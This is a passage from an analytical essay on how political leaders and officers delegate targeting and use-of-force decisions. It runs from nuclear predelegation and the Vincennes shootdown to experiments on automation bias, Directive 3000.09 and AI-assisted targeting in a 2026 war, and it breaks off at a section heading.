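Parts of those instructions are still secret. One passage, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covers the case where a nuclear attack on the United States has actually occurred and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. Its counterpart for the Atlantic requires the commander to warn crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. That safeguard requires either a crew that can turn back or a machine built with the same option.

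Eisenhower worried that his commanders would pass the authority further down without his approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for RAND, later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that the admiral in charge there had done this, giving similar authority to officers below him. He reported that radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of most days, and that the officers' own links to Hawaii failed just as often. If Ellsberg was right, ordinary radio failures partly met a condition intended for a national catastrophe. Anyone who writes a rule for an autonomous weapon faces the same danger, because a lost link to headquarters could mean that headquarters was destroyed or only that an antenna broke.

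Eisenhower's background as a general does not explain predelegation, since documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued it. If so, officers held advance permission to use nuclear weapons while Johnson was choosing which bridges to bomb in North Vietnam. Eisenhower also refused permission to commanders who had time to ask for it. In 1958, according to The New York Sun, he ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait.

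Peter Feaver argued in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) that leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington stops a rogue officer, but it may also stop a loyal one after Washington has been destroyed. In an article on new nuclear states published around the same time, Feaver argued that governments delegate more authority when they might have to respond quickly, and less when they distrust their officers.

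Conventional targeting involves the same trade-off at lower stakes, as in Santoro's example of the white van. An important difference between predelegation and handing the decision to a program is that Eisenhower's commanders could doubt a report of an attack and wait. A program launches when its conditions appear to be met, unless someone has programmed it to allow for doubt.

Several governments have promised to keep people in nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second pledge is narrower, because it would allow a program to tell a president that missiles were on the way. Neither pledge is legally binding or provides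 for inspection, and Russia had made no comparable promise when Biden left office. Congress wrote a similar principle into its defence act for 2025. A new president can abandon a joint statement with Xi but can't repeal an act of Congress, although the provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

### How a ship's captain could start a war

An officer may also be able to start a fight without a politician's decision. American standing rules of engagement give commanders the right and the duty to defend their units against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack. The rules also apply in peacetime, and the commander on the scene judges whether the other side intends to attack.

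Two incidents in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War failed Feaver's test in different ways. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* never fired back, a failure of the "always" half of the test. Revised rules then stressed that captains need not wait for the other side to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board, a failure of the "never" half.

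The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system for tracking and attacking aircraft. Crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared their reports with the system's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

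Others accept the recordings but dispute how much they clear the ship's system of blame. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen. Later analysts also found that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant aircraft that was actually descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received data about that other aircraft. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby American frigate, thought the airliner posed no threat and blamed the aggressiveness of the *Vincennes* and its captain, Will Rogers.

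The recordings establish what the system detected, but not why the crew believed something else. Letting Aegis decide would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because in automatic mode the system could fire at anything that met criteria set by the crew. It would have spared the airliner if the criteria required a military code, but fired sooner if they covered any aircraft approaching from that Iranian airfield.

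Rogers told the task force commander that he intended to fire, and the commander agreed, provided the ship issued a warning first. The commander's approval added little protection because he was relying on the same mistaken report. A minister who reviews a strike using only the estimate that came with the proposal is in much the same position.

Iran called the attack deliberate, but it did not widen the war in response, and within weeks it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. A country less exhausted by eight years of fighting might have responded differently. Such incidents would become more likely if automatic defences spread from ships under missile attack to routine patrols. Suppose a navy has 200 uncrewed boats, and each has 50 close encounters a year with foreign vessels. If the software mistakes one harmless encounter in 10,000 for an attack, the fleet will open fire without cause about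 once a year. Because every boat would run the same software, the whole fleet would be prone to the same mistake, while the mistakes of human captains vary.

### Speed, blame and trust

The need for speed explains much of this history. In both Vietnam and Kosovo, political leaders reviewed fixed targets such as bridges but left moving ones largely to commanders, because a truck would be gone before a two-week review ended. This difference within each war is stronger evidence than any comparison between wars, because the leaders, the officers and the enemy were the same for both kinds of target. The need for speed also explains how Johnson could be strict about conventional bombing and apparently permissive about nuclear retaliation.

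The speed of targets doesn't explain the changes in presidential rules since 2013. The Trump administration loosened the rules after taking office in January 2017, and the Biden administration tightened them after taking office in January 2021, with no matching change in how fast suspects in Somalia moved.

Expected blame helps to explain which fixed targets politicians wanted to review, such as those in central Belgrade, and why Powell acted after Al Firdos. It affected officers as well as politicians. But leaders have reason to keep the decision if they expect to be blamed whatever happens, and to delegate it if they think an officer will take the blame. Fear of blame can therefore explain almost any arrangement after the event, and it predicts little unless we first know whom the public will hold responsible.

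The argument that trust mattered rests heavily on the contrast between Johnson, who kept the Joint Chiefs away from his lunches, and Bush, who had promised to let his generals fight. But Johnson also feared a war with China, and Bush faced no comparable danger in Iraq. Trust probably mattered, but the two wars were too different for the comparison to show how much.

Civilian or military background explains delegation less well than any of these factors. A retired general was president when nuclear predelegation began, and his civilian successors apparently kept it. Retired generals ran the Pentagon under both the loose rules of 2017 and the strict ones of 2022. All these cases come from the United States and its allies, where civilians always had the final say, so they show how widely delegation varies under civilian control but not what a military government would do.

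If speed is the main influence, targeting software will make political approval harder to maintain even if no leader decides to give it up. Over Kosovo, higher authorities reviewed 495 fixed targets in 78 days, or about six a day, and still fell behind. Reviewing the same share of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran in 2026 would have meant reading more than 8,000 files. No cabinet could do that properly, so ministers would have to approve whole categories of target in advance or rely on summaries, which the same software might well have written.

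## Surveys and experiments on AI in targeting

A minister who reads summaries of thousands of target files, or an officer who approves strikes one by one, may follow software when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Researchers have recently begun to measure both errors in soldiers, and to ask officers, cadets and voters which military uses of AI they trust or support.

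### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. To make the groups similar, the study used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

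After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds that counted. In most of these, an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right, so about half of the advice was wrong.

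Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Both percentages understate how often people followed bad advice when they got it, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. The cadets made 20 such errors in 516 trials and the public made 143 in 1,592. If the AI was wrong in half of those trials, as the design implies, the cadets followed bad advice in 8 per cent of the trials where they got it (20 of about 258) and the public in 18 per cent (143 of about 796).

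Kahn and colleagues get nearly the same figures from a statistical model limited to 870 trials in which the AI gave wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they estimate that the chance of following the bad advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These adjusted figures are the better guide to what happens when a targeting program is wrong. On either measure, the cadets' error rate was less than half the public's.

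One possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a doubtful source. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

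The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the AI was right in only about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of correct advice, almost 90 per cent of those 258. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answer must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten trials where the AI was right, although they had been right in three out of four practice rounds.

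The count more likely includes cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Judging by the arithmetic, much of what they call aversion may be agreement, which is a bigger problem. Their experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether cadets refuse good advice, though it is fairly good evidence about whether they follow bad advice.

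The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any kind of advice. In the tables, cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent, but the text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. In both sets the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, but the actual rates are uncertain.

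According to the figures in the text, the cadets cared more about testing than about whether the adviser was human. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. They were about as likely to switch for an AI as for a human analyst. The young members of the public responded little to either difference.

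Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-judged trust. The response is sensible, but it could not have helped in this experiment because the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. An officer who relies on a targeting program's certificate likewise depends on whoever issued it.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI protected the cadets from following bad advice, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. About 14 per cent of them answered both questions of a short quiz correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the international survey from which the public sample came. But in the statistical model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

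The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't require technical knowledge. But they attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the tools that appeared in those three years. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public came from countries as different as Sweden and China. The researchers contacted 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small amount of course credit, so more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to take part. American students at civilian universities, surveyed in 2025, would have made a better comparison.

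Real targeting software may also be more dangerous than the AI in the experiment because it is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who sees an AI make a mistake in every other round has reason to stay alert, but might stop checking a program that was right 19 times out of 20. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, such as failing to notice an enemy aircraft because the AI gave no warning.

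### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to an actual strike decision than the aircraft task, whose imaginary scenario involves no deaths. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

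*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

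The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advice much the same. The stakes may explain the difference, since other research suggests that people become warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious. If so, officers would be most careful with software when many civilians are at risk, and might be less careful with it in the routine strikes that make up most of a campaign.

It isn't clear that the Israeli participants were making a mistake. Suppose officers approve 60 per cent of strikes when analysts recommend them and 50 per cent of the same strikes when software does. The officers are wrong to discount the software's advice if it is as reliable as the analysts, but right to be warier if it makes more errors. An experiment that changes only the named source of a recommendation can show that people treat software differently, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

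The results also seem to conflict with press reports that Israeli officers spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. An officer who trusts the software too much and one who applies a permissive rule would both approve most recommendations, so it would be hard to tell from the approvals which explanation is right. Training might help an officer who trusts the software too much, but a permissive rule would have to be changed by commanders.

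Even officers who distrust AI software may order more strikes because of it. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who rejected 90 per cent of the system's targets would still approve 1,825, about 18 times as many as the analysts found. He fears that AI will remove a practical restraint on armies, which have never had the capacity to strike everything the law allows. His argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on anyone trusting the software too much.

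### What American officers want from an AI weapon

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at his own college and the Naval War College. Most of the respondents were between 36 and 55, and many future generals and admirals will come from their ranks. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute. He cautions that the sample doesn't represent the American armed forces as a whole.

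In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that differ in several features at once so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings. Lushenko asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust.

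Nine features varied at random between versions:

- the platform (ground, air or space) and the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- the precision of the system and its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed, the number of American soldiers saved and the contribution to the mission
- who regulated the technology, and which other country had adopted it

One officer might read about an airborne system that carries out strikes without human control, kills no more than two civilians and is subject to no regulation, and another about a ground system that collects intelligence under international rules. Because the features vary independently, the effect of autonomy on trust is the difference between the average rating of all the fully autonomous systems and that of all the systems under shared human and machine control. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from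 0 to 1, and the table gives the main effects on that scale.

| Change in the system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 (statistically weak) |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
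| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Officers trusted a system less once it killed more than about 20 civilians, whatever it contributed to the mission. One respondent would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Lushenko takes these answers as evidence against the view that remote weapons erode soldiers' concern for civilians.

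That may be right, but the officers knew from the description how many civilians each system would kill. A commander approving a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the system itself. The officers' answers show that they care about civilian deaths, but don't show whether they would notice if a program underestimated them.

Officers trusted systems that people and machines control together more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. They were particularly wary of full autonomy in strikes, a combination that lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable." Still, officers rated fully autonomous systems 0.59 on average, slightly on the trusting side of the scale. Only the systems most lethal to civilians fell below the midpoint, at 0.47.

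Lushenko emphasises the officers' preference for international regulation, but trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is safer to conclude that officers preferred some regulation to none. In the Triangle Institute survey, most officers wanted to insist on their own view of the rules of engagement. Officers may still welcome regulation of AI because a rule that settles in advance how a technology may be used can protect them from blame, while a politician who removes a bridge from the target list only hinders them. Lushenko likewise suggests that approval from Congress may help to shield commanders when mistakes happen.

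Which other country had the technology made little difference to the officers. They did not trust a system more because China or Russia had adopted it, and a few said they trusted it less because an adversary might have learned how to counter it. Rivalry could still lead armed forces to buy AI, but apparently not by making officers think it is more reliable.

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", meaning the advice that leaders receive about war. But the officers read about a technology that the Army uses in battle, and Lushenko's Modern War Institute article describes the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. The battlefield description fits the question better, so the results are more relevant to targeting than the title of the 2026 paper suggests.

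### Approving what they do not trust

Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two colleges that month. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that was used either on the battlefield or for strategy, and was overseen by either people or machines. The fifth read a description that specified neither the use nor the oversight. All the officers then rated how much they trusted and supported the technology.

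Lushenko (2023) reports in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers were most opposed to strategic AI under machine oversight. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the fifth group, and support was 18.3 per cent lower. When people oversaw the strategic AI, trust was only 10.5 per cent lower.

Officers gave more support to battlefield AI under machine oversight, the type closest to an autonomous weapon system, than to any of the other three types. They supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which their leaders regard as essential to defeating a powerful enemy. He also suggests that some officers feel obliged to accept a form of warfare they don't like.

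Officers can hold both attitudes without contradicting themselves. In the earlier model of delegation, trust concerns only the chance of an error, while support also depends on how bad the error would be and how much the officer gains by using the machine. Suppose an officer expects a machine to add a 2 per cent chance of a serious error, which the officer counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss is 2. With the same low trust in the machine, the officer should reject it if the time it saves is worth 1 but accept it if that time is worth 5.

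The experiment shows that officers can report low trust in a technology and still support it, so their distrust may not limit the use of AI. It may do so in a slow campaign against fixed targets, but in a fast war against an enemy with similar weapons, the same officers could approve a system they expect to make mistakes. The experiment doesn't prove that they would, because supporting a technology in a survey is easier than activating it over a town.

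The two experiments also had different results on rivalry. In the second, officers who feared that the United States would fall behind in an arms race tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the technology did not increase their trust. The conjoint result is better evidence about cause because Lushenko assigned the adopting country at random. The correlation in the second experiment may arise because officers who already like AI worry more about missing out on it.

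### Younger soldiers, other armies and voters

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute article that the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission, which meant accepting more mistaken strikes for the sake of military success.

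In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow question the common assumption that young soldiers will readily trust AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, their research has found soldiers who trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Lushenko adds that the cadets, like the war college officers, did not want to hand decisions over completely to machines. Cadets may therefore accept an inaccurate system more readily than their seniors do but still want a person in charge of it.

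There is less evidence from other countries. Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that they judged AI by much the same considerations as the Americans, whether it was used for battlefield, campaign or strategic decisions. He describes earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers as more descriptive than experimental, and says it did not specifically address trust in working alongside machines. Descriptive surveys can show what soldiers say they want, but not which feature of a system would change their minds.

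Soldiers' wish to protect their own side doesn't always lead them to prefer more automation. According to the Modern War Institute article, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that American troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the findings. Drones keep pilots out of danger, but the soldiers who need air support may feel safer with someone in the cockpit.

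In studies that Lushenko reviews, the public, like the officers, favoured accurate systems and human control. The risk of hitting the wrong target reduced Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons more than other considerations did. Regulation raised officers' trust in AI, but in one of the reviewed studies it made no difference to public support. This is the clearest contrast between soldiers and civilians in the research, but it comes from separate surveys that asked different questions, and the civilians were voters rather than ministers.

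Public opinion could also affect how much political risk ministers run when they delegate targeting to AI. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans on how a machine's autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the system and blame for civilian deaths. Lushenko cites the paper, among other research, for the tendency to blame machines when people and machines work together. However, Zwald and colleagues asked about blame for drone operators, and voters might still blame a minister even if they forgave the operator.

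### Trust, reliance and the decision to delegate

Different studies measure trust, reliance or willingness to delegate, and people who score high on one may score low on another. Trust is a belief that a system will perform as expected. Reliance is what someone does with the system's advice. Willingness to delegate is a readiness to hand the system a step in targeting, often for a whole class of cases and before anyone has seen the particular target.

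In Kahn and colleagues' data, the cadets scored 0.61 on a scale of trust in AI and the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed bad AI advice less than half as often. This difference would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust, but some of it appeared in answers to more specific questions. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points, even though the cadets were more excited about AI and saw more beneficial uses for it.

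Relying on AI also differs from being willing to delegate to it. Participants in the aircraft experiment always make the final decision, as do officers who approve strikes using a replica system. Neither group was asked whether a human should have to make that decision. To measure willingness to delegate, researchers would have to let people choose that rule themselves.

Suppose a program produces 1,000 recommendations and gives each a confidence level. Of the 600 with high confidence, 2 per cent are wrong, as are 10 per cent of the other 400. A cautious decision-maker would have analysts check all 1,000. Another might exempt the high-confidence group, which would save 600 checks but let 12 errors through. A third might abolish the checks and accept 52 errors. These choices would resemble the decisions that ministers and generals make, and would show how much each person was willing to delegate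 and how many errors they would accept in return.

Lower automation bias among officers would not show that they are less willing than civilians to delegate targeting to AI. An experienced analyst who rarely follows bad AI advice might still choose to abolish human checks, knowing that there are only ten such analysts for 5,000 targets a day. A politician who would accept almost any AI recommendation might insist on human checks because he or she fears bad press.

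Kahn and colleagues also argue that if an armed force orders its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the people who wrote the order, not from the operator's psychology. Experiments on individual operators cannot detect such errors. Detecting them would require studying the committees, staffs and ministers who approve procedures, or at least teams in which one person sets the rules and another has to follow them.

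### The missing officials

These experiments sampled cadets, serving personnel and members of the public, but no ministers, ministerial advisers or civilian defence ministry officials. The closest substitutes are the security analysts in some of the work Lushenko reviews, who, like ordinary citizens, preferred non-lethal uses of AI. Horowitz and Kahn have studied attitudes to AI among American local officials, who don't approve air strikes. The Triangle Institute surveyed both influential civilians and officers in the late 1990s, so it is possible to compare the two groups.

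Members of the public are weak stand-ins for ministers, especially in the aircraft experiment, where Kahn and colleagues limited the sample to people aged 25 or younger to match the cadets. This suited their purpose but made the civilians less like the people who run defence ministries, who are usually decades older. Participants also lose nothing if they misidentify an aircraft in a survey, while a minister who approves a bad targeting system may face an inquiry or an election. Ministers also reach decisions after arguments among advisers, and the mix of advisers can change the outcome, as Jost, Kertzer and colleagues found for Cold War crises.

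Surveys of the public may be better evidence of how ministers think than of what they want. If people in general tend to defer to a system that displays high confidence, ministers probably do too. In their original survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. People with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot. A minister who has sat through one briefing on AI might be in the same position. That would affect how well the minister judges a system, but it is weak evidence of whether the minister would gain or lose politically by delegating to it.

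Cadets have similar limits as substitutes for generals. Kahn and colleagues argue that West Point is worth studying because many of the Army's future leaders will come from it. But those leaders will first spend decades in the service, and most of their classmates will leave or retire at lower ranks. Both the experience and the selection could change the group's attitudes. In Lushenko's surveys, the reserve cadets accepted less accurate systems than the war college officers did, which is direct evidence that rank or age matters. Generals also make different decisions from the cadets in the aircraft experiment, who decided whether to take one piece of advice, because a general decides how much checking thousands of recommendations should get.

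The war college officers are closer to the people who will make such decisions, but there were fewer than 100 of them, all American, with no civilians for comparison. It is therefore unclear how their aversion to civilian deaths compares with a defence minister's. American war colleges also teach civilian officials from the Pentagon and other departments, so a researcher could give colonels and civilians in the same classroom identical information about a targeting program and ask which of its recommendations a person must check.

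## The United States since 2012: civilian policy and military doctrine

No one seems to have published a survey asking American officers and the civilians who oversee them the same questions about targeting software, but both groups have left a record of decisions. Civilians in the Pentagon write the policy on autonomous weapons, and officers write the doctrine on targeting. In 2026 American forces used AI to help choose targets in a major war, officers revised their doctrine, and the president ordered a new policy.

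### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then the civilian deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which set the rules for autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, also a civilian deputy secretary, approved the department's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explained the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

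The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the revision, pointed out.

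A commander can exercise this judgement before the weapon finds a target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square of desert for half an hour and attack any enemy tank. Nobody approves each attack. The commander has judged in advance that anything in the square that looks like a tank probably is one, and that few civilians will be nearby. The directive requires the drone to keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get instructions from the operator.

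Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, depending on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt from this approval, if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile aimed at a particular column of tanks is exempt, but the same missile would need approval if the operator sent it to look for any tank of a certain model, because a model is not a specific group.

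The directive also exempts weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. It has similar exemptions for defending deployed drones and for using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them, so the directive appears not to cover it.

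Every other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Two civilians and one military officer review it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. All three reviewers must agree each time, so either civilian or the officer can stop a weapon. Among other things, they check whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off. Before fielding, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

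In cases of urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to this waiver and to how little anyone outside the department knows about the reviews. In 2019, seven years after Carter signed the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required a review. In January 2023, an official declined to say whether that had changed. The prospect of a review may have discouraged proposals, designers may have kept their weapons within the exemptions, or the armed forces may not yet have wanted weapons that required review.

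The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide proposals, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Advocates and experts told the outlet that the revision had turned a vague process into one that people could follow. A clearer approval process may encourage proposals. These civilian decisions set conditions but do not rule out a larger role for machines.

### AI in the Iran war and the school at Minab

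The directive had little bearing on the 2026 war with Iran, in which planners relied on software that made recommendations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic. His figures work out to about 500 targets a day, or one every three minutes. During the Kosovo air campaign, NATO's commanding general approved about ten fixed targets a day.

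Stanley's figure does not measure how much the AI did for each target. A program might have found a building that no analyst had noticed, or it might only have matched an aircraft to a target that officers had chosen months earlier. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in selecting targets. He recalled that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

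During the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* puts the death toll at 157 or more, most of them students.

Many people asked whether AI had picked the school. Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, writes that later reporting points to outdated intelligence rather than AI as the likely cause. Her article is an opinion piece that summarises other people's reporting, so it can't settle the matter. The Pentagon has announced an investigation, and its findings should be better evidence.

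Outdated intelligence and AI can both be part of the explanation. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks because it was one ten years ago. An analyst could copy the mistake into a target file without using AI. An AI program that drew on the same database could also copy it, then rank the building highly on a list that a commander has little time to read.

Software might also catch such a mistake. According to Bloomberg, several targeting experts hope automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to examine. Someone horrified by Minab could therefore reasonably want more automated checking while leaving all approval to people.

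American forces were using AI in targeting before the current administration took office. Marijan cites an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike for which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

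In April 2026 the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, completed a revision of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The revision isn't classified, but the Joint Staff has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revision and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop to initiate each action. It envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

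In other passages, the Joint Staff warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use. But if a program initiates an attack, a commander can control the timing only by setting conditions beforehand or by stopping the attack once it begins.

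A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official described the present and the new chapter concerns the future. But the assurance covers only "critical" decisions, and the official did not define that word. The statement is also in some tension with Directive 3000.09, which allows some defensive weapons to select and attack targets under supervision without senior review. The official may not count those weapons as AI.

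The 2023 directive requires the chairman to follow it when writing doctrine for autonomous weapons, so the doctrine does not override civilian policy. The directive already permits weapons that initiate attacks while a person monitors them, subject to senior review or an exemption. The new chapter matters because it treats such weapons as likely to be used in future targeting generally, not just in emergencies such as a missile attack on a ship.

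Officers may not have added the chapter entirely on their own initiative. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, which suggests that work began under President Biden. But the previous edition dates from September 2024, and the Joint Staff finished the new one after Hegseth had led the department for more than a year. Bloomberg describes the new edition as part of the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI.

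### The president orders a new directive

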